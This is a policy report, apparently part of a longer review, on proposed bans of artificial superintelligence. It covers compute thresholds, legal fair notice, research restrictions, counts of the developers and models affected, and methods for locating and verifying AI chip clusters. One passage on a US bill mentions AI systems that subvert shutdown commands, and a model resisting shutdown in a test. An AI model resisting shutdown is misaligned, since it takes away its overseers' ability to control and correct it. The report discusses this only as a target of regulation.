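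Supervision of large data centres means inspectors and monitoring equipment, but the chips stay where they are and remain the owners' private property. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues compare this to renting from a cloud company and do not consider it onerous, but it might be for a hospital that bought its own servers to keep patient records on its premises.

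The number could also change. The commentary on the related draft from If Anyone Builds It discusses cutting the line to 8, which the book describes as clearly safe. The commentary argues that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The lower line would put the laboratory with two servers under supervision and make enforcement harder. It would also double the time the largest unsupervised cluster needs to reach each limit, from two years to four for the main prohibition.

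### Prediction and fair notice

Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict models by what they can do. They use training compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

The same uncertainty creates a legal problem for a pure capability ban, because a developer who cannot predict what a model will be able to do cannot know whether training it is a crime. Under the principle of fair notice, people must be able to tell in advance whether the law forbids what they plan to do. American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague to meet this standard.

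*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US proposal by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. When the two members of Congress announced the bill on 3 September 2026, Sanders's office called it "forthcoming", but the Washington Examiner reported in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that he had introduced it.

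Their definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. This is a lower bar than in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose organisers describe superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A developer would need to know how many tasks make a broad range and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. The modification clause is even harder to apply, because a model may become illegal after its developer has released it if an outsider discovers an easy way to improve it.

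The announcement makes the boundary less certain. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The bill's summary leaves that ability out of the definition of superintelligence and instead has a new federal agency supervise its removal. A developer whose model resists a shutdown command in a test would have committed a serious crime under the announcement's version, but would have to fix the model under the summary's.

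Defenders of a capability ban can partly answer this objection by pointing out that some companies have said they intend to build superintelligence, and can hardly claim that the law gave them no warning. A legislature could also limit the crime to people who knew what they were building, which would protect a researcher who built superintelligence by accident. But prosecutors would then have to prove that a developer knew what a model could do when its abilities had surprised everyone. The penalty would deter companies that announce their goal more than those that keep quiet about it.

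Another solution is to let developers ask before they act. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until the new agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. That would give notice to the companies under review, but it would add a form of licensing to the ban. The agency's threshold for advanced development would determine who is supervised, and everyone below it would still have only the definition to go by.

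A compute limit does better on this test, because a developer can compare the planned size of a run with 10^24 before starting it. The weak point is the presumption that anyone who exceeds the limit is trying to build a superintelligence. In an ordinary criminal trial the prosecution has to prove intent, and many courts would resist inferring it from the size of a run. National legislatures could avoid this problem by making the oversized run itself the offence and applying the presumption only between states.

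Compute limits can also change at short notice. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the governing council extends it. A company could start a lawful training run on Monday and find on Tuesday that it exceeds the new limit. The power to change limits quickly leaves developers with less certainty but allows a faster response to a new training method.

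Other American bills avoid the problem by not banning an ability. The title of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which senators received in March, refers to buildings, which officials can recognise without testing a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. It would bind few companies, but leave them free to build a superintelligence as long as they could turn it off.

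### Researchers as well as chip owners

If the agreement covered only chips, it would regulate only chip makers and cluster owners. Articles VIII and IX also restrict research. Scher and colleagues argue that without these restrictions, progress in algorithms would make even consumer computers dangerous, and they do not want anyone to monitor consumer computers.

Article VIII covers research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on more efficient AI chips and on methods of training across scattered sites. Members may not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. This part of the agreement binds anyone who might do such research, whatever hardware they own.

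The paper estimates that the authorities would have to follow about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. This figure comes from adding up the contributors named in the reports on six leading models, which gave 2,708, and allowing for companies that do not publish such lists. Wider definitions would include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, the million or so who work for the relevant hardware companies, or the millions or tens of millions who have some technical knowledge of AI.

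Article IX suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures are plausible for 5,000 people but not for tens of millions. They are also more intrusive than counting chips, because officials would be monitoring people for what they know. The authors reply that the restrictions should be as narrow as possible and that most researchers want to obey the law. They concede that a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and that an intelligence agency could easily miss such work.

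Fair notice is a problem here too, because a physicist can count operations more easily than she can judge whether an idea would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence. The draft addresses this with a research division that sorts restricted work into controlled and prohibited categories and answers questions about the boundary. That would help people who already suspect their work is restricted, but someone in another field who makes a relevant discovery by accident would have no reason to ask. The draft therefore also requires secure channels for reporting such discoveries.

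### States that do not join

Some states will probably refuse to sign, and a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it. Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after the second country ratifies it. Any two countries could therefore bring it into force, even two with no AI industry, but it would not prevent anyone elsewhere from building a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition does not need every country as a member if it includes the right ones. They start with the United States and China. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the two enforced the pause elsewhere.

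Enforcement relies on control of the supply chain. Article VI requires monitoring of chip factories and a halt to AI chip production wherever monitoring is not feasible. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. A company in a non-member country could still rent computing time in a member's data centre, but inspectors would monitor what it did there, and the coalition could end that access. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, a country that could not replace them would gradually lose computing capacity. Joining would restore its supply, which gives reluctant governments a reason to sign.

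This gives the coalition practical power over people whom the agreement does not legally bind, but only if the main suppliers join. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and Taiwan's disputed status could keep it from signing. Taiwan is not a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the paper proposes something similar for chips. China's chip industry poses a different risk, because outsiders could buy from it if China refused to join or later withdrew.

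The governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus, even on short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. As drafted, either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. In the related draft from If Anyone Builds It, a council of 15 approves inspections by majority vote. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it reflects where the power lies and can act quickly. They also expect the two countries to monitor each other with their own intelligence services. Governments outside the council might see less reason to accept the rules if the two strongest members can block inspections of their own sites.

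Withdrawal is another weak point. A member can leave on 12 months' notice, but must first surrender its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government that has decided to leave in order to build a superintelligence has little reason to do either. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. The authors mention stronger safeguards, such as devices that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

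Force remains the last resort against non-members. Members promise not to retaliate against another member's protective action under the agreement, but non-members have made no such promise and could treat a strike on a data centre as an act of war. The research ban also does not bind scientists in non-member countries. If those scientists found a way to train capable models with far fewer chips, refusing to sell chips to their countries would have less effect, and the coalition would have to rely more on sanctions, sabotage and military threats.

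## Counts: how many firms, data centres and models a rule covers

No government has adopted any of these prohibitions, so no authority has had to count the companies one would cover. The closest official figures come from the United States Department of Commerce, which in 2024 proposed two rules that would have required companies to report large training runs but would not have banned any.

### Two official estimates

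The narrower proposal, published in September, was *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency. It would have required quarterly reports on any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have covered anyone who owned or was building a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, if the machines exchanged data at over 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have declared their plans six months ahead and had 30 days to answer questions on topics such as their safety test results.

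The bureau expected reports from "between zero and 15 companies", all of them rich technology firms. Zero was possible because the training threshold then exceeded all or virtually all models in use. But the rule would have bound more than 300 million people, because a "covered U.S. person" included every American citizen, permanent resident and company, as well as anyone located in the United States. A company that stopped its large training runs would also have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report, so the number of companies under supervision would have fallen more slowly than the number doing large runs.

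The bureau estimated that the paperwork would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. CCIA, a technology trade association, divided this among 15 companies, which gave 333 hours each, and objected that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. It asked for one or two reports a year instead of four, but offered no alternative estimate. Even at ten times the bureau's estimate, the reports would occupy fewer than two full-time employees at each of 15 very large firms.

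The bureau gave no separate count of data centres, but its cluster threshold limits how many could be covered. A cluster would need about 50,000 H100s to exceed the threshold at their 8-bit speed, or about 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. The proposal did not specify a number format. The world had 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, enough for about 300 clusters of 50,000. The real number must be much lower, since many chips are in smaller sites. The same calculation gives a maximum of almost 900,000 clusters for the sixteen-chip threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

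The department's other proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2024), would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The bureau estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms.

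The lower figure is a core group of about 25 providers, on the assumption that they sell all their services directly. For the upper figure, the bureau added the 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau had classified as telecommunications resellers in 2020. The bureau had no data on how many of these firms resold cloud computing, but acknowledged that most probably did not. About 99 per cent were small businesses by the bureau's measure.

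The cost estimates were even further apart, from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The higher cost is about 630 times the lower, although the higher count of firms is only 73 times the lower. The rest of the difference comes from assumptions about how much each firm would have to do. For example, the low estimate assumed that only half the firms would spend any time learning about the rule, because many already collected similar information. The bureau's estimate of its own costs is unreliable too. The bureau budgeted $409,200 to review 500 notifications, but the staff numbers, hours and pay it listed multiply to just over $1 million.

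The count depends mostly on the definition of a provider. The proposal covered any American who offers processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software, including through free trials and "virtual private servers". A small firm that rents out parts of ordinary servers for hosting websites would qualify even if it owned no AI chips. This breadth suited the rule's original purpose, which was to catch hackers who hide behind rented servers, since a hacker may need only one server. The bureau considered exempting small firms but decided against it because attackers could then use them.

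A rule aimed only at AI training could ignore anyone without thousands of AI chips. The bureau believed that four large providers dominated the cloud market, so such a rule might cover closer to four firms than 1,837. The broader rule could have affected more than 1,837 firms, because American providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers check customers. The bureau could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because only the providers knew it.

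Neither proposal had become a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. The September proposal was meant to carry out that order, but the identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so they kept part of their legal basis. In January 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models, but its published estimates are only forecasts of which companies would report.

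### Statutory thresholds and the developers above them

Legislators have since put similar thresholds into law. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York chose a higher one and combined it with a test of company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern.

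The best public evidence on who is above these thresholds is Epoch AI's list of named models, which ends in mid-2025. It contains 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. Twelve developers made them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. Those three are American, as are Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Inflection. ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu are Chinese, Mistral is French and Aramco is Saudi. The United States and China therefore had jurisdiction over ten of the twelve developers at that date.

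Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives no figure for eight other models. Based on the published figures, raising the threshold tenfold reduces the number of developers covered from twelve to two.

A revenue floor excludes fewer firms. If a legislature combined California's $500 million revenue floor with Europe's lower compute threshold, it would probably exempt the three smaller start-ups, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu, and still cover the other nine firms. The floor will exempt more firms as training gets cheaper, because most newcomers will be small.

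A reporting law can reasonably exempt small companies from the paperwork. In a prohibition, exempting companies with little revenue would leave a dangerous gap, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors can train a very large model before it has sold anything. A training-cost threshold like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 would cover that start-up but miss anyone who found a cheap way to train the same model.

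It is also hard to tell from outside whether a model exceeds a threshold. Epoch AI identified 22 more models that it thought were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out. Six of the 33 models on its main list have estimates within about 20 per cent of the threshold. For example, Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI counted it anyway because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used 10^25.

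When developers publish too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An authority relying on public information would therefore not know exactly whom to supervise, so it would need developers to report their own totals.

Even exact totals would not settle how many models or companies the law covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by Kumar and Manning (2025), gives several reasons. The European rules may not apply to a model available only in China, or to one released before the duties began in August 2025. They cover general-purpose models, and it is unclear whether a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora is one. The count could also rise if the law treated companies that modify someone else's model as developers.

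### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Kumar and Manning, working at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out to estimate how quickly the number of models above a fixed compute threshold would grow. They started with the total computation available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes.

They first estimated how fast that total grows. Records of past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while a forecast based on chip production and data-centre construction suggested 3.4. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, for a combined rate of about 4.1. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to inference, experiments and other work.

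They then varied the largest run's share of each year's training compute between 5 and 50 per cent. This choice strongly affects the forecast. At most two developers can train at that scale if one run takes half the total, but as many as twenty can if it takes 5 per cent.

The computation not used by the largest model is split among smaller models in a fairly stable pattern. In 2023, the models in the data used 1.35 × 10^26 operations in total, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25. Models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra, including Gemini Ultra itself, used about 90 per cent of the total. Models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size used about a tenth as much as that top group. The top group's computation was enough for two models as large as Gemini Ultra, or for 24 models a tenth of its size. Kumar and Manning filled each group with randomly chosen models until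 its share of the computation ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times.

Epoch AI published its own forecast a month later. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how much computation the money spent on the largest training run would buy, and assumes that other models will be spread below that level much as they have been since 2010. The table gives the median forecasts, with the 90 per cent ranges from Kumar and Manning in brackets. Every number includes models from earlier years.

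| End of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | not given |
| 2029 | not given | not given | 235 |

The two forecasts are close for 2026 but far apart for 2027. Their agreement for 2026 is weaker evidence than it appears, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI also considered scenarios in which investment stalls or booms, and its forecasts of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2029 ranged from 61 to 528.

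The actual counts for 2020–2023 always fell within the ranges that Kumar and Manning's method predicted, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from 2017–2023. Their estimate for 2024 is a somewhat better test. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run to match the data.

More recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's list had reached 33 models by mid-2025, already within the range forecast for the end of that year. But according to 2026 data in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the installed stock grows at a similar rate, the 4.1-fold growth that Kumar and Manning assume would require the share of it in use to rise by nearly two-thirds every year. A share that began at 20 per cent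 would reach 100 per cent in just over three years, so the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 may be too high.

The forecasts also miss some models, because the database includes only publicly known models that are notable for some reason, such as high cost or many users. Almost every model near the frontier qualifies, but many smaller ones do not. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, of which only 156 were notable. The lower a legislature sets the threshold, the more these forecasts understate the number of models it covers.

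None of these figures counts developers, and Epoch AI left forecasting their number to future work. In mid-2025 its list had almost three models per developer. At that ratio, 165 models would mean 60 developers, but there would still be only twelve if the existing companies made all the new models. The difference matters to an authority because it can license a company once but may have to examine every model.

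The number of models also depends on how a rule defines one model. Epoch AI's forecast counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that required a separate report on each would count them as two.

Both forecasts also assume that large training runs remain legal. If a prohibition worked, there would be no new models above its threshold. The authority would still have to supervise everyone who would otherwise have trained one, including companies that have the chips but have not yet built such a model.

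### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A regulator can keep the number of models manageable by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. In an example from Kumar and Manning, the regulator checks the size of the largest existing model every three months, and any new model at least a tenth as large must meet extra reporting requirements.

Under this kind of rule, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A narrower rule that covered models at least a third as large would catch 6 to 8 a year. The ranges are wide, running from 6 to 35 for the tenfold rule. Epoch AI's median forecast for the same tenfold band is 11 models in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56.

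The 165 models above Europe's fixed threshold are a total for all years up to 2028, so that figure isn't directly comparable with these 15 or so models. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 alone. The moving threshold would therefore cover about two-thirds fewer new models that year.

A moving threshold keeps down the number of models a rule covers by releasing models that were once under supervision. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the training compute of frontier models. If the largest run grew at that rate, a model as large as today's largest would fall below the threshold in about a year and a half. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, that model will be just as dangerous once it is no longer supervised.

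A moving threshold also makes little sense as a prohibition. It rises only when someone completes a larger run, so if nobody may train a model within a factor of ten of the largest, the threshold stays fixed. The number of people who can afford a run at the threshold would then grow as it would under any fixed limit.

### Counting the suppliers

The numbers are smaller and more stable further up the supply chain. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and three companies make processors at the leading edge: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Samsung also makes high-bandwidth memory, and together with SK Hynix and Micron it produces nearly all of it. An authority could therefore supervise all three stages by dealing with six companies, although each chip and memory maker has several plants to inspect.

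The stage with the fewest firms does not necessarily limit production. According to Epoch AI, shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit, limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. Memory deliveries would therefore have given inspectors a good check on how many AI chips manufacturers could have made.

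Chip designers are harder to count. Epoch AI tracks chips from five: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. But Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, so a rule on "suppliers of AI chips" might cover Google, Broadcom or both. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is about 13 per cent of the world stock at the start of the year, so a register of chips would quickly go out of date.

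The register would also have to record each chip's type. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 most of it.

Regulators could also monitor the industry through Nvidia's sales. Four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI, which cites the company's disclosures. The other half came from a larger and less well-known group of buyers.

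Ownership of the chips is more concentrated. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most. This concentration helps a regulator who wants to supervise a few owners, but the capacity owned by everyone else also grew. Their share fell from 37 to 29 per cent, but the world total grew by far more than the roughly 28 per cent needed to offset that fall.

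Twenty-nine per cent of 15 million is about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for about 290 clusters of 15,000, each able to complete a run of 10^26 operations within six months. Some of this capacity belongs to Chinese companies and to well-known firms such as the cloud company CoreWeave, but Epoch AI can attribute a significant minority of the world total only to "Other". An authority would have to identify those owners before it could supervise them.

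OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, so the largest users are not the same group as the largest owners. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A rule covering only these five developers would probably miss more than half of the world's capacity, while one covering the five largest owners would miss 29 per cent. Google and Meta are in both groups, so a rule covering both would apply to eight companies.

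The table brings the main counts together.

| What is counted | Number | Date | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting under the September 2024 proposal | 0–15 | 2024 | Companies outside the United States |
| Cloud providers under the January 2024 proposal | 25–1,837 | 2024 | Foreign resellers |
| Models above 10^25 operations | 33, and 22 uncertain | Mid-2025 | Unannounced models |
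| Developers of those 33 models | 12 | Mid-2025 | Firms able to train one that have not |
| Models above 10^25, forecast | 103–306 | End of 2028 | Most models that are not notable |
| Models above 10^26, forecast | 45–148 | End of 2028 | Most models that are not notable |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest, forecast | 7–35 | During 2028 | Older models |
| Makers of extreme ultraviolet machines | 1 | 2026 | Machines already sold |
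| Makers of leading-edge processors | 3 | 2026 | Makers of older types of chip |
| Makers of high-bandwidth memory | 3 | 2026 | Very small producers |
| Chip designers that Epoch AI tracks | 5 | 2025 | Smaller designers |
| Owners of 71 per cent of AI computing capacity | 5 | End of 2025 | Owners of the other 29 per cent |

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are among the five largest chip owners, but none is among the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list. They had more than enough chips to train a model with over 10^25 operations, so a count of developers leaves out some of the companies best able to become developers. The smaller owners in the "Other" category may also be able to train such a model, but they are harder to identify than these three because nobody has published a list of them.

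## Engineering studies: finding chip clusters and checking their use

An authority that supervises chip owners has to find the chips and then determine what the owners use them for. If the law also restricts research, the authority has to monitor work that needs hardly any chips. Researchers have studied all of these tasks, mostly by reviewing proposals and interviewing experts, but have tested very little in practice.

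### Finding clusters

Large clusters are easy to spot because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.25 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for a 20,000-chip cluster. A site with 100,000 chips therefore needs about 125 megawatts before cooling. The substations and transmission lines needed to supply it are visible even in public satellite images, and the waste heat shows up in infrared.

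Scher and colleagues conclude that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. Inspectors would visit any place with unusually high power use, and might have to check every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody had turned one into a data centre.

These estimates are untested judgements by people who advocate the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, is more cautious about the smaller size. An electricity company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, slightly less than 10,000 H100s need, but the load alone does not show that the customer runs AI chips. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. That is probably an undercount because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites, and the industry has grown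 since.

The two assessments are compatible. Power data would narrow the search to perhaps one or two thousand sites, and inspectors could visit them all. Nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 facilities.

Smaller clusters are much harder to pick out. A hundred H100s need about 125 kilowatts. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres exceed 100 kilowatts, and large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses also draw power continuously. Sixteen chips need only about 20 kilowatts. Intercepting communications helps little because the chips in a training cluster exchange data over an internal network that outsiders cannot see.

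The table combines these power needs with the assessments of Scher and colleagues and the deadlines they propose for registering clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Power before cooling | How hard to find | Deadline for registering clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 megawatts | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 megawatts | Unclear | Day 10 |
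| 100 | 125 kilowatts | Possibly quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | Challenging | Year 2 |

For size thresholds of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline is close to the time a cluster at the threshold would need to perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's main limit. Larger clusters with the same deadline would reach the limit sooner. For example, 900 chips would need only 13 days, but officials would have until day 100 to register them. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives members 120 days to find every cluster of more than sixteen chips.

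Satellites and power data are of little use for finding clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips, so domestic officials with legal powers would have to look for clusters of between 16 and 10,000. They would require every owner above the 16-chip threshold to report, and compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors. They would also interview the technicians who build data centres, and search premises where the records did not match. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners to hand over chips, buying broken ones so that nobody repairs them, and running sting operations against illegal dealers.

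They rate even sales records and inspections as only somewhat useful for finding domestic clusters near the sixteen-chip threshold. At that size, the authority depends mostly on owners reporting their clusters and on catching illegal sales.

All this assumes that the government wants to find the chips. If it is running a secret project, other states have to rely on what they can learn from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests tracking important components through customs records and using electricity grid data, which a state might have to obtain through espionage.

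Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and knowing where the chips are remains useful even if a developer spreads a training run over several buildings. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centres periodically. The obstacle is political, because owners and governments have to let the inspectors in.

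### Checking where chips are

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know that the chips stay there. They can count the chips, install cameras and return to recount them. This could start at once, but it takes a lot of labour.

A remote check would estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a server. The server, at a known location, sends a coded question that only that chip can answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. Several servers can narrow down the area.

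*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this method as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. H100s already contain secure hardware that could respond to the queries. Ansari cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Barnett and colleagues rate location tracking in hardware "low", their term for technology without even a functional prototype. Ansari's rating differs partly because it applies to a software version that runs on existing chips. Ansari agrees that a version with strong protection against tampering still needs research.

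How much protection is needed depends on who owns the chips. The check works only while the key inside each chip stays secret, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough against a determined government. They expect tracking through software updates to work better against private owners, although owners could decline the updates.

### Establishing what a cluster is doing

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location whether its owner is running an existing chatbot or training a new model. Scher and Thiergart propose first excluding hardware that cannot support a large training run because it contains no AI chips or too few of them. Owners would declare what they have, and inspectors would confirm it. Only the remaining sites would need close monitoring.

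Excluding small sites is risky, however, because several can work on one training run over a network. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with 5,000 chips, and conclude that the authority may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

For the remaining sites, one of their proposals is compute accounting. The operator records every job, and verifiers check part of the record, for instance by repeating some of the work on a computer that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a prohibited run.

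The accounts would have to be very accurate. An H100 running at half its 8-bit speed needs about 281,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations. A data centre with 5,000 H100s has 43.8 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 99.3 per cent of them to rule out a computation of that size.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that log their activity, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

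Verification needs this many layers because it can fail in several places. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules, and that known data centres did nothing else. It also has to confirm that no large data centre is hidden, because even perfect monitoring of declared sites achieves little if a state can run an undeclared one.

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and a review of earlier research. They believe states could eventually be confident in such a system, but expect that the technical layers could still be circumvented until engineers solve a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work.

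The six layers are also meant to cover the use of thousands of chips over several months, which is a larger scale than the limits in the draft treaties. Two thousand H100s running for three months at half their 8-bit speed would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or 16 times the main limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Baker and colleagues set their scope this high partly to avoid intruding on small users. Enforcing the draft's lower limit would take more precise methods and affect more people.

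They also doubt that verification could keep AI below a fixed level of compute or ability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced models while others prepare defences.

### Test results and development times

The best published result is in workload classification, in which software infers from outside measurements what kind of job a cluster is running. According to Ansari, such software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were. This result holds for cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the method on users who try to mislead it.

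Inspectors would have false alarms to check even if every user were honest. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless jobs, a data centre running 10,000 of them a month would generate 500 false alarms. Ansari found no published error rate for power readings alone.

Scher and Thiergart suggest another approach, which is to limit the hardware so that data flows quickly within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slowly in and out of it. The slow connection could carry text to and from a chatbot's users, but not the much larger quantities of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. Ansari is less optimistic about building the limit into chips, because training methods that need less communication are advancing rapidly.

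Most of the other technical methods exist only as designs.

| Method | What exists now | Work still needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Ready to use | None | Barnett and colleagues |
| Workload classification | 95 per cent accuracy with cooperative users | Engineering, to withstand deception | Ansari |
| Location checks by signal delay | Suitable secure hardware in H100s | Engineering | Ansari |
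| Secure processor beside each AI chip | Designs | Under 2 years for one version, then fitting it to existing chips | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure counter of operations inside each chip | Designs, and counters meant for debugging | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to reach enough chips | Ansari |

The times are forecasts, and there is little sign so far that anyone is meeting them. A 2024 estimate gave two to five years for on-chip methods that could withstand a government that feared exposure. Scher and colleagues still used that range in November 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since the estimate appeared.

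Experts also disagree about which methods are ready. Barnett and colleagues give their highest grade to monitoring at data-centre level, which includes workload classification. The year before, Scher, one of the three authors, wrote with Thiergart that classifying workloads by measurements such as power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. The high grade is therefore more plausible for monitoring cooperative companies than for monitoring rival governments.

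Until better verification methods arrive, the draft treaty relies on a fallback. If officials cannot verify that a set of chips is doing only permitted work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is far easier than checking what they are computing. But a shutdown would also stop permitted uses, such as running existing models, so the burden on harmless users would depend on how soon the better methods worked.

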